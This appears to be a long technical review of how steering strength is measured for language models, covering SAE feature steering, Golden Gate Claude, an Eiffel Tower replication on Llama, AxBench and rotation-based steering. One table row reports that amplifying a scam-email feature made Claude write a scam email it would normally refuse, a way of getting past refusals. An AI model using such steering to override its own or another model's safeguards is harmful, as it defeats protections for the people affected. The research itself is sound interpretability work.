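| TopK | 0.142 → 0.301 | 0.192 → 0.325 | 0.174 → 0.300 |
| BatchTopK | 0.133 → 0.516 | 0.194 → 0.464 | 0.161 → 0.353 |
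| JumpReLU | 0.131 → 0.238 | 0.155 → 0.448 | 0.113 → 0.258 |
| Gated | 0.117 → 0.303 | 0.132 → 0.395 | 0.122 → 0.143 |

Before feature selection, the architectures' scores differ by at most about 0.06 on a scale that goes up to 2, and no architecture is best on all three models. Choosing better features usually raises the score much more than changing the architecture does. Wang and colleagues conclude that BatchTopK gives the largest and most stable scores after selection, but ReLU did better on Gemma-2-9B in this comparison. Another chart in the paper shows BatchTopK at 0.424 on that model instead of 0.353, which would put it ahead of ReLU. The scores after selection are probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best.

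The study mainly tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features steer better. It measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature and then predict which texts would activate it. Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering score (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features, and was absent or slightly negative in SAEs with more than 500. After feature selection, the overall correlation fell to 0.08 and was no longer significant.

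Clear labels are even less useful for choosing individual features. When Wang and colleagues steered with only the most interpretable tenth of each SAE's features, the average score fell by 35% on Gemma-2-2B and 19% on Gemma-2-9B, but rose by 10% on Qwen2.5-3B.

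## Golden Gate Claude and the Eiffel Tower Llama: multiples of a feature's maximum activation

In May 2024 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had clamped the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the highest value the feature reached in the text used to train the SAE. *Golden Gate Claude* then announced a public version of the steered model, which stayed online for about a day. A researcher later tried similar multiples on an open model, which produced gibberish.

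### The multiples Anthropic used

Templeton and colleagues state all their steering strengths as multiples of a feature's maximum activation. A negative multiple subtracts the feature's vector, although the encoder never produces a negative activation.

| Feature | Multiple of the maximum | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Described itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge in directions to a shop |
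| Errors in code | 3 | Invented an error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | Ignored a real bug |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Revealed a word it had claimed to forget |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and self-criticism |

They usually tried values between −10 and 10, and found that values around ±100 made the model repeat a single token or produce other nonsense. Interesting results typically required values beyond the feature's natural range. They suspect this is because a feature is normally active alongside related ones, while steering changes only one. For example, the most active features on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge" include one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks.

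A few months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics on the same model, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. For all of them, accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The bridge feature was not among the 29, but its multiple of 10 is well outside that range, so conversations with the model at that strength don't show that it could still do ordinary tasks.

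### The case for the unit

A multiple of the maximum has a natural reference point, because a value of 1 is the strongest response that the feature gave to real text. It also cancels the arbitrary scales of the SAE. For a feature that is silent at a token, clamping it to m times its maximum adds a vector of length

m · f_max · ‖d‖ · C

where f_max is the maximum activation, ‖d‖ is the decoder norm and C is the constant for the SAE's input scaling. Rescaling the SAE changes f_max to match, so the push stays the same.

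Dividing by the residual norm r gives the relative dose:

η = m · η_max, where η_max = f_max · ‖d‖ · C / r

The quantity η_max is the length of a feature's contribution at its maximum activation, divided by the residual norm. Two features steered at the same multiple get the same relative dose only if they have the same η_max. At ten times the maximum, a feature with an η_max of 0.05 gets a relative dose of 0.5, while one with an η_max of 0.3 gets a relative dose of 3.

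The shared range across Anthropic's 29 features is some evidence that a multiple that suits one feature also suits others in the same SAE. However, Anthropic didn't publish the features' maxima, and if these were similar, a fixed injected norm would have worked equally well. A test of general knowledge also measures only damage, so the score could stay high because steering with a feature had little effect on anything.

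### The Eiffel Tower feature

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the Golden Gate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Using an existing SAE, Louapre found an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15, about halfway through the model, with a maximum activation of 4.77. Louapre understood Anthropic's usual range to be 5 to 10 times the maximum, which would mean coefficients of about 25 to 50, but coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

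Louapre then added the feature's vector at coefficients from 0 to about 15 and scored the model's answers to 50 prompts at each coefficient. Below 5, the model behaved almost normally. Between 5 and 10, it mentioned the tower increasingly often but wrote less fluently and followed instructions less well. Above 10, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best average score was at 8.5.

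The residual norm at layer 15 was about 15, so with a decoder vector of length 1 the figures convert as follows.

| Setting | Coefficient | Multiple of the maximum | Relative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's own maximum | 4.77 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Effects begin | 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Best average score | 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| Top of the useful range | 10 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| Almost always gibberish above this | 20 | 4.2 | 1.33 |
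| Five times the maximum | 23.9 | 5 | 1.59 |
| Ten times the maximum | 47.7 | 10 | 3.18 |

At ten times the maximum, the added vector would be more than three times as long as the activation. If the two were at right angles, the original activation would account for about 9% of the squared length of their sum, compared with 76% at the best setting.

These doses may be underestimates for ordinary tokens. Louapre measured the average norm on the opening lines of *Moby-Dick*, and a first token with a very large norm would raise that average. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's measurements imply a typical norm of about 13 at layer 19 of the same model. If ordinary tokens at layer 15 had a norm of 10, the best dose would be 0.85, but the multiples in the table would not change.

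The best coefficient also depends on the prompt, even when the feature, layer and model are fixed. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

### Steering against a simple instruction

Louapre tested the best coefficient on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for mentioning the tower, following the instruction and fluency. The baseline was the same model without steering, given a system prompt telling it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

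The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency, compared with 1.55 for fluency from the prompted model. The harmonic mean of the three ratings was 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for prompting.

Even at the strength with the best average harmonic mean, 0.44, at least 56% of the answers had at least one rating of zero. Ratings are 0, 1 or 2, so an answer's harmonic mean is zero if any rating is zero and at least 1 otherwise. For the average to be 0.44, at most 44% of the answers can have avoided a zero.

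Other work on feature steering has found similar side effects. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares prompting with an automatic steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, and finds that steered text often loses coherence. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that clamping features in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model didn't refuse any of the benchmark questions, so refusals can't explain the drop.

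Sampling settings also affect how usable a strength is. Louapre lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which makes the choice of tokens less random, and added a mild penalty for repeated tokens. These changes made the text more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. A report that a coefficient "breaks" a model is therefore incomplete without these settings.

### Clamping against adding

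Louapre also tried clamping the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 times its vector. The model mentioned the tower more, and its other scores didn't get worse, but Louapre doesn't give the size of the gain in the text. *AxBench* found that adding worked better than clamping on Gemma models. The two studies used different models, concepts and SAEs, so they don't show which method is better in general.

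It isn't obvious why clamping improved the concept score but not fluency. On the last token of "Eiffel", where the feature can reach 4.77 on its own, adding 8.5 raises it to about 13.3, which is in the range that produced gibberish. Clamping holds it at 8.5. If clamping fixes the encoder's output, which is never negative, it can't raise the feature by more than adding does at any token. Its main benefit should therefore be preventing collapse, which should have improved fluency too.

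Louapre suggests that the model may activate "suppressor" features that work against the steering, and that clamping may overcome them. But steering at layer 15 can change that layer's activations at later tokens only through the words the model writes. Any other counteracting effect would have to arise in later layers, which the clamp doesn't control. The result would be easier to explain if the code had clamped the component of the layer's activation along the feature's vector, because that component can be negative and clamping would then add more than 8.5. A replication has to specify whether it clamps this component or the feature's own activation.

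The comparison may also have favored adding, because Louapre had chosen 8.5 as the best strength for adding and didn't search for a separate best strength for clamping.

### Why ten times the maximum worked on Claude

The difference between clamping and adding can't explain why steering worked on Claude at a much higher multiple. The Eiffel Tower feature is active on only about 0.007% of tokens, so at five times its maximum, clamping and adding would both apply a steering strength of about 1.6 to nearly every token. Templeton and colleagues likewise steered Claude in contexts where the features were normally inactive.

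The amount of text used to find the maximum doesn't explain the gap between Claude and Llama either. A larger sample can raise the maximum but not lower it. If 4.77 is too low because the sample was small, the best strength for Llama was less than 1.8 times the true maximum, and the gap is wider. If Anthropic found a higher maximum by searching more text, its tenfold clamp was a larger push. More text would probably not have changed Llama's figure much, since the seven highest activations listed for the feature lie between 4.66 and 4.77.

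Different standards of success explain part of the gap. Templeton and colleagues showed selected examples, while Louapre averaged scores over hundreds of prompts. Several of Anthropic's examples also used multiples of only 2 or 3, close to Louapre's best value of 1.8. Even so, Claude kept most of its general knowledge at five times the maximum, while Llama rarely wrote readable text at that strength.

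Layer depth probably doesn't explain the gap, because both experiments steered near the middle of the model. A mismatch of units is possible. Expressing the coefficient as a multiple of the maximum activation cancels the SAE's scale only if both are in the same units, and Louapre compared an encoder's output with a coefficient applied directly to the residual stream. If the encoder's inputs had been scaled from a norm of 15 to 64, the norm used to train the Llama Scope SAEs, an activation of 4.77 would correspond to a length of only 1.1 in the residual stream. Five to ten times that would be 5.6 to 11.2, almost exactly the range that worked. This probably isn't what happened, because published SAEs are often converted to take raw activations, but one undocumented scale factor could account for the whole gap.

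Another possibility is that the bridge feature contributes only a small share of the residual norm even at its maximum. For a tenfold clamp to give Louapre's best dose of 0.57, η_max would have to be about 0.06, compared with 0.32 for the Eiffel Tower feature. A rough calculation shows that this isn't absurd. Anthropic's SAEs averaged fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance. If 300 features at right angles shared 65% of an activation's squared length equally, each would have a length of √(0.65/300), or about 5% of the norm. But a feature at its maximum is presumably well above an equal share, so the actual dose was probably higher than this estimate.

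Very large dictionaries could also lower each feature's maximum activation by splitting a concept among several features. The published examples fit this idea. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of 5 or less for the features they identify as coming from the SAE with 1 million features, and 10 for the bridge and scam email features, which come from the SAE with 34 million. But they chose these examples and strengths by hand, and 5 was enough for another feature from the larger SAE.

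Louapre steered several Eiffel Tower features at once to see whether steering a single feature works poorly because the features that normally accompany it are missing. Steering two or eight features gave only marginal improvements over one. This counts somewhat against Anthropic's suspicion that single features need large multiples for the same reason, although the features may have been redundant and the search for good strengths was noisy.

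Claude 3 Sonnet may also tolerate larger relative doses because it is a larger or more robust model. Hao and colleagues compared coefficients for Llama 3 8B and 70B, but not relative doses, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

Under Anthropic's input scaling, the Golden Gate dose was about 10 · f_max / √D, where f_max is the feature's maximum activation and D is the width of the residual stream. If D were 10,000, a maximum activation of 6 would give a dose of 0.6, and one of 30 would give a dose of 3. Anthropic has published neither f_max nor D, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the dose was unusually large.

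### Further evidence from Llama 3.1

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined Anthropic's claims using Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama Scope SAEs. They could steer the model with many features, but the strength required varied greatly.

A feature for coffee's effects on health changed the answer to "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee at a coefficient of 5. At 6 the answer mentioned tea before coffee, and by 8 its grammar was starting to break down. Another coffee feature worked at 2, while some had no visible influence below 10. A tennis feature changed the favorite sport in the model's output from baseball to soccer at 1 and to tennis at 2.

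These settings cover a wide range of doses if the decoder vectors have a length of about 1 and the norm is close to the layer number, as Louapre found for the chat version. The coffee feature at layer 18 worked at a strength of 2, a dose of about 0.11. A feature for lists at layer 16 produced a readable list of plant pigments at a strength of 15, a dose of about 0.94. Half the residual norm is therefore not a general rule, even for this model. The prompt probably matters too, since a question about drinks already makes coffee a likely answer.

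Each of these results comes from a single random seed and 70 tokens of text, so the change from coffee to tea could be due to chance. The researchers also penalized repeated tokens, which may have hidden the kind of collapse that Louapre saw.

Ronge and colleagues compare their useful range of coefficients with Anthropic's range of −5 to 5, but their coefficients, unlike Anthropic's, are not multiples of a feature's maximum activation. The paper also describes them in two incompatible ways. The main text describes adding the feature's current activation times the coefficient, which would have no effect when the feature is inactive. The appendix describes multiplying the feature's vector directly by the coefficient. Only the second description explains how steering with the tennis feature could affect a prompt where the feature was probably inactive.

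Ronge and colleagues also found features for which the maximum activation is useless as a unit. One, labeled as about weight loss, has a listed maximum of 100.5 at layer 20, but reaches it only on the special token that marks the start of a text. If ordinary tokens at that layer have a norm of about 20, steering at one times the maximum would be a dose of about 5, far above any that worked for the Eiffel Tower feature. They could still steer with this feature by choosing the coefficient directly, though the results were somewhat erratic. Excluding the start token when computing the maximum would avoid this problem.

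## AxBench: how choosing the strength affects a ranking of methods

A comparison of steering methods doesn't need a common unit if each method runs at its own best strength. *AxBench*, which a Stanford team released in January 2025, ranks SAEs, differences of means and other steering methods against prompting and fine-tuning this way. SAEs did badly, but two later papers report much better scores for them, and one attributes the poor results partly to how the benchmark chose its strengths.

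### How the benchmark sets the strength

AxBench tests steering on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, at layers 10 and 20, and Gemma-2-9B, at layers 20 and 31. Each of the four settings has 500 concepts. The concepts come from the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs SAE features, so each one has a matching feature in a Gemma Scope SAE.

For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 strengths, in up to 128 tokens. A language model rates each answer on concept, instruction and fluency, and the answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, as in Louapre's test. AxBench picks the strength with the best average score on five of the instructions and reports the score at that strength on the other five.

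The coefficient is a product of two numbers:

α = steering factor × maximum activation

All the steering vectors have length 1, with one exception discussed below, so α is also the norm of the injected vector. For an SAE feature, the maximum activation is the highest value listed on Neuronpedia. A difference-of-means vector has no encoder, so its activation at a token is the dot product of the residual stream and the vector. AxBench takes the maximum of this over its own test texts, about 72 per concept. The steering factors range from about 0.2 to 5, with wider gaps between the larger values.

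Suppose an SAE feature has a maximum activation of 60 and a difference of means has a maximum activation of 150. A factor of 2 for the first adds a vector of length 120, and so does a factor of 0.8 for the second. The factors don't need to agree, because AxBench searches for a separate one for each method and concept.

### The ranking

The table gives the average scores at the chosen strengths. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small addition to its weights. ReFT-r1, introduced in the AxBench paper, trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. A supervised steering vector is trained only to make text about the concept more likely.

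| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

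Some of these gaps are small enough that a different search over strengths might reverse them. At layer 31, the difference of means beat the SAE feature on only 52% of concepts, counting ties as half. The gap between SAEs and prompting is far larger, and choosing better strengths alone probably wouldn't close it.

ReFT-r1's lead over the other steering methods also doesn't depend on choosing a strength. AxBench plots the concept rating against the instruction rating as the steering factor varies, which gives a curve for each method. Changing a method's unit of strength relabels the points on its curve without moving them. At any given instruction rating, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating.

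Prompting no longer has the highest score in every setting on the leaderboard in the *AxBench* code repository. HyperSteer, which trains a network to produce steering vectors from descriptions of concepts, scores slightly higher than prompting at layer 20 of the 2B model (0.742) and the 9B model (1.091).

### What a separate search for each method leaves unsolved

A search can only find a good strength that is on its grid. If a feature works only between 3.2 and 3.8 times its maximum, a grid that jumps from 3 to 4 misses it. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, which is above this grid's highest value. A method that works over a wide range of strengths is much less likely to have its good strengths missed than one with a narrow range, even if both are equally good at their best.

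The same factors can also amount to quite different relative steering strengths for different methods, so the grid doesn't cover the same range for each. SAE maxima come from a larger collection of text than the other methods' maxima, which tends to make them higher. If a difference-of-means vector overlaps with the average activation, its dot product can include a part that is the same for any text.

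Choosing a strength from five answers is also noisy, particularly for weak methods. As with Louapre's scores, any rating of zero makes an answer's score zero, so an average of 0.140 for SAEs at layer 31 means that at most 14% of the answers scored above zero. Suppose a feature's best strength produces an answer that scores above zero 20% of the time. The chance that all five tuning answers score zero is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the results would then give no basis for preferring that strength. Testing on separate instructions prevents lucky tuning answers from inflating the final score, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen strength.

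The supervised steering vector shows how much the handling of strength may matter. It came last, and it is the exception to the rule about length because the team found it hard to steer with at length 1. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) also trains a single vector to make text about the concept more likely, but multiplies it by a randomly chosen factor during training so that it learns to work over a range of strengths. This newer vector scored 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580 in the same four settings, beating ReFT-r1 in all of them.

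The researchers also ran 72 training runs to find good settings for each combination of method and training objective, so the random factors aren't the only change. But they write that the random factors made training and tuning much more stable. With a new training objective as well, the vector reached 0.756 on the 2B model at layer 10, ahead of prompting at 0.698. A method's rank can thus depend on whether it was trained to work at the strengths used in the test.

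### Choosing features by what they do to the output

The benchmark's SAE scores also depend on which feature is used to represent each concept. Neuronpedia's labels mostly describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from the text the model writes when steered with that feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes an "output score" to find features that affect the output in the expected way.

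They first pass the feature's decoder vector through the model's final normalization and output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the vector most directly favors. They then steer the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked of these tokens. The output score is the increase in

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

for that token. It is close to 1 if steering makes one of the favored tokens almost certain, and close to 0 if steering leaves them all unlikely. Features in early layers mostly have scores near zero.

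This test also depends on the choice of strength. Arad and colleagues use a factor of 10 for every feature, although the best factors for three of the good output features they show were 1.6, 4 and 6. At a factor of 10 the model may already be repeating itself, so the score partly measures which word it repeats. For example, a feature for the word "primary" made the model repeat "school", while a feature for hair made it repeat "hair". Only the hair feature had a high output score, and it also produced coherent text at a lower strength.

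In Arad and colleagues' tests on the 9B model, removing features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, an 86% improvement, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a 21% improvement. The filtered scores are roughly three times the original SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but the unfiltered features in these tests already scored higher than the originals.

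They suggest that the higher baseline comes from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. How they calculated the score may matter more. They average each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean of the averages. The original benchmark takes the harmonic mean for each answer first and then averages the results. Suppose one answer is rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 1. Both answers score zero in the original benchmark, so their average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 1, and a score of 1. Averaging first can never give a lower score, and it raises the score most when answers often have a zero among their ratings, as steered answers do.

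Arad and colleagues also set the strength differently. Their unit is the highest activation of any feature on the prompt, rather than the steered feature's own maximum, and their factors go up to 100. They choose the factor by counting concept words relative to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a language model, and use the judge only for the final score. This probably puts their method at a disadvantage, because AxBench tunes the factor on the same score it reports.

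Filtering also removes concepts from the test, so the filtered average covers only concepts whose feature passed, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method. The result is therefore good evidence that some SAE features steer much better than others, but weaker evidence that SAEs can compete with supervised methods on a given list of concepts.

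*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior aren't the best choice for steering it. Features whose vectors are similar to the direction found by a trained classifier tend to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including features that split one concept between them.

### The rebuttal from May 2026

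Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They report SAE scores close to the LoRA baseline, though still behind prompting. They clamp each feature to 20 values, from 100 to 575 in steps of 25, and choose the best value for each feature. They present this as a correction because, by their account, AxBench used one strength for all features.

That account is wrong, because the paper that introduced *AxBench* describes choosing the best factor for each method "independently for every concept". It also charts how often each factor was best, which would make little sense if all concepts shared one factor. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* also describes selecting the factor separately for each concept when it follows the benchmark's protocol. Even a shared factor would not have given every concept the same strength, because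 the benchmark multiplies the factor by each feature's maximum.

The new search is different in other ways, as the table shows.

| | *AxBench* | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Adding | Adding | Clamping |
| Unit of strength | The feature's own maximum | The highest activation of any feature on the prompt | One unit of feature activation |
| Values tried | 14, from about 0.2 to 5 | 14, from 0.4 to 100 | 20, from 100 to 575 |
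| Answers used to choose a value | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Basis for the choice | Judge's score | Concept words and perplexity | Judge's score |

Using 15 answers instead of five should make the choice of strength more reliable. In the earlier example, the chance that a strength with a 20% success rate scores zero on every tuning answer falls from 33% to about 4%. Jørgensen and Hansen repeat the split between tuning and test answers many times and average the results, which further reduces the noise.

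But they also changed the concepts they steered toward. They took labels from the tags on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. After removing rare tags and features with a low output score, they kept up to 50 matches per site. The resulting concepts are often simple, such as baseball or China. They also used sparser SAEs, with about ten active features per token, at layers 17 and 32 of the 9B model.

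The new concepts seem to be easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. The LoRA baseline comes from the original benchmark, which used the old concepts and layers. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new concepts, so the "close to LoRA" result compares scores from different tests.

Their other experiments suggest that the improvement came mainly from the choice of features, and probably from the simpler labels. When they steered with 100 random features using the Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with the benchmark's low SAE scores. If they tuned the strengths for these features in the same way as for their own, better strengths alone didn't help much. Features chosen by their method steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, while the output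 score and the sparsity of the SAE made only a modest difference. A direct test of the effect of strength would run the old and new strength searches on the same features and labels.

The judge can also limit what a search over strengths achieves, because every strength scores zero if the judge doesn't recognize the feature's effect. With a cavalry feature, for example, the model changed "The chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a horse, and the judge gave it zero for the concept.

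The new features scored close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap is in fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the Llama Scope SAEs, but couldn't steer it well. They don't give a separate range of strengths for this model. In both Gemma Scope and the processed Llama Scope SAEs, one unit of feature activation is a push of length 1. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a mean norm of 772 on Gemma-2-2B-it, so strengths from 100 to 575 would be 0.13 to 0.74 times the norm, although the 9B model's norm may be different. On Llama, the measured norms were about 15 and 35, so even a strength of 100 would be three to seven times the norm, and Louapre almost always got gibberish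 above 20. If Jørgensen and Hansen kept the same grid, it contained no usable strength for Llama, and we can't conclude anything about the features from the failure.

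## Seven models steered by angle

A steering vector of the right length for Gemma can be several times as long as a typical Llama activation. To avoid this problem, several researchers propose stating steering strength as an angle of rotation toward the steering direction. Rotating an activation by 30 degrees is the same geometric change whether its norm is 15 or 1,500.

### From relative dose to angle

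Take an activation of length r with a concept score of c before steering. It has a part of length cr along the steering direction and a part of length r√(1 − c²) at right angles to it. Steering at relative dose η adds ηr to the part along the direction and leaves the rest alone. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is

‖h′‖ = √((cr + ηr)² + r²(1 − c²)) = r√(1 + 2cη + η²)

and the new concept score is the part along the direction divided by this length:

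c′ = (c + η) / √(1 + 2cη + η²)

The norm r cancels out of the score. If c = 0 and η = 0.5, the new score is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, and the activation turns by about 27 degrees and grows 12% longer. The same dose has a different effect on a token with a different starting c.

| Score before | Score after, at η = 0.5 | Turn | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.12 | 30° | 0.81r |
| −0.3 | 0.21 | 29° | 0.97r |
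| 0 | 0.45 | 27° | 1.12r |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 23° | 1.24r |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 17° | 1.36r |

Activations that already point toward the concept turn least and grow most in norm. The angle isn't proportional to the dose, and no dose can turn the activation past the steering direction. From a score of zero, doses of 0.5, 1 and 2 turn the activation by 27, 45 and 63 degrees, and the dose of almost 10 in Turner and colleagues' anger example would turn it by about 84 degrees.

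### Two ways to steer by rotation

In Angular Steering, Vu and Nguyen choose a fixed plane in activation space. One axis is a difference of means for the behavior, and the other is the main direction in which that difference varies from layer to layer. Before every attention and MLP layer, they rotate the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle, using the same angle throughout the model, and leave the rest unchanged.

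They favor an angle partly for practical reasons. A coefficient has no upper limit and needs retuning as activations grow with depth, while an angle stays between 0 and 360 degrees. They also argue that the model's behavior depends on the direction of an activation, since normalization discards its length.

The change of unit seems to make tuning easier without making steering stronger. In Vu and Nguyen's refusal test, addition with carefully tuned coefficients scored almost the same as rotation on all six models. Both operations moved the activation within the plane that contains it and the steering direction. The formulas above predict this agreement, since both operations can reach the same directions and normalization removes the difference in length.

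In the fixed plane, however, the reported angle alone doesn't determine the concept score. If a share p of the activation's length lies in the plane, rotating that part to an angle θ from the steering direction gives a score of p · cos θ. At θ = 0, a token with p = 0.6 scores 0.6 and a token with p = 0.2 scores 0.2.

*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) rotates the whole activation toward the steering direction and keeps its length. The strength t is the fraction of the remaining angle to cover, so t = 0.5 turns an activation 120 degrees away by 60 degrees and one 80 degrees away by 40. A gate lowers t for tokens that already lean toward the desired behavior. To justify ignoring length, the paper reports that the average norms for true and false answers differed by less than 1% at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

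Keeping the length fixed doesn't prevent oversteering. When You and colleagues raised the maximum rotation from 0.5 to 1 on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the share of truthful answers rose from 59% to 97%, but the share of informative ones fell from 92% to 12%. When Dalili and colleagues later applied the method to the same model, steering for truthfulness cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, from 48.7% to 1.0%, while contrastive addition cut it to 15.8%.

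Researchers also need to state whether they rotate activations by an angle or to an angle. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) compared their rotation with Angular Steering at the same angle and layers and got very different behavior, especially from smaller models. They attribute the difference to changes in norm, but Vu and Nguyen's published formula preserves the norm exactly. The difference may have arisen because one method rotated activations by the stated angle and the other rotated them to it.

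### Where the concept information lies

Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions behind these methods, that an activation's direction encodes concepts and that steering should preserve its length. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Of their four datasets, one covers truthfulness, one covers toxic comments and two cover the sentiment of movie reviews. For each model and dataset, they computed a difference of means from 256 pairs of examples.

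They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell positive examples from negative ones. One probe received the raw activation, another received the activation scaled to length 1, and a third received only the norm, which is the activation's length. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, accuracy on SST-2 movie reviews was 92.5% with raw activations and 92.4% with scaled ones. Probes given only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

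This is good evidence that the direction of the activations encodes these concepts, though some of the comparisons are weak tests. Norms at the last prompt token vary little in the Llama and Qwen models, so removing length hardly changes the activations relative to one another. Gemma-2-9B-it is a harder test because its norms vary much more, and its probes did about equally well with and without length. But a probe shows only where information is, and a change in length might still affect what later layers do.

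### Six methods matched on concept score

To separate angle from length, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six ways of steering along the same direction.

| Method | Change to each token | Keeps the length? | Same final score for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Add a fixed vector | No | No |
| Renormalized addition | Add a fixed vector, then restore the length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Add whatever amount brings the score to γ | No | Yes |
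| Rotation to a target | Turn until the score is γ | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Turn by the same number of degrees | Yes | No |
| Scaled rotation | Turn until the score is γ, then multiply the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For methods without a common final score, the study tuned the strength until the average score reached the target. The amount that had to be added to each model's activations depended heavily on their size, and Gemma needed a much wider search. The angle needed depended far less on their size, which supports using rotation in practice.

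The targets were γ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Solving the earlier formula for the dose that takes a token from c to γ gives

η = γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c

For a token whose score starts at zero, the four targets correspond to relative doses of 0.10, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98. The Eiffel Tower Llama's best dose, 0.57, would raise such a token's score to about 0.5.

Aparin and Gaintseva measured side effects by each model's perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, relative to its perplexity without steering. The table shows averages for scaled rotation. Gains are in percentage points on the measure used for each of the four datasets, such as the share of generated reviews that were positive.

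| Target score (γ) | Relative perplexity, original length | Relative perplexity, 20% longer | Gain, original length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The matched additions also did less damage than pure rotation at high strengths. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude from these results that steering strength needs two numbers, an angle that sets the concept and a length that determines whether the model can still write coherently.

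The factor of 1.8 comes from comparing two settings that nobody would use, with perplexity at 152 and 84 times its normal value. At γ = 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its benefit, the extra length lowers perplexity by about 1%. At γ = 0.5, the reduction is 22%, but the model already performs poorly. Length is therefore worth reporting, but in this experiment it matters much less than angle at the strengths a user would likely choose.

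### Why length might matter at all

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation with a larger norm has more capacity, so the model can express the concept without displacing other information. But scaling the whole activation doesn't change the concept's share of it, and normalization cancels the scaling before the next layer processes the activation.

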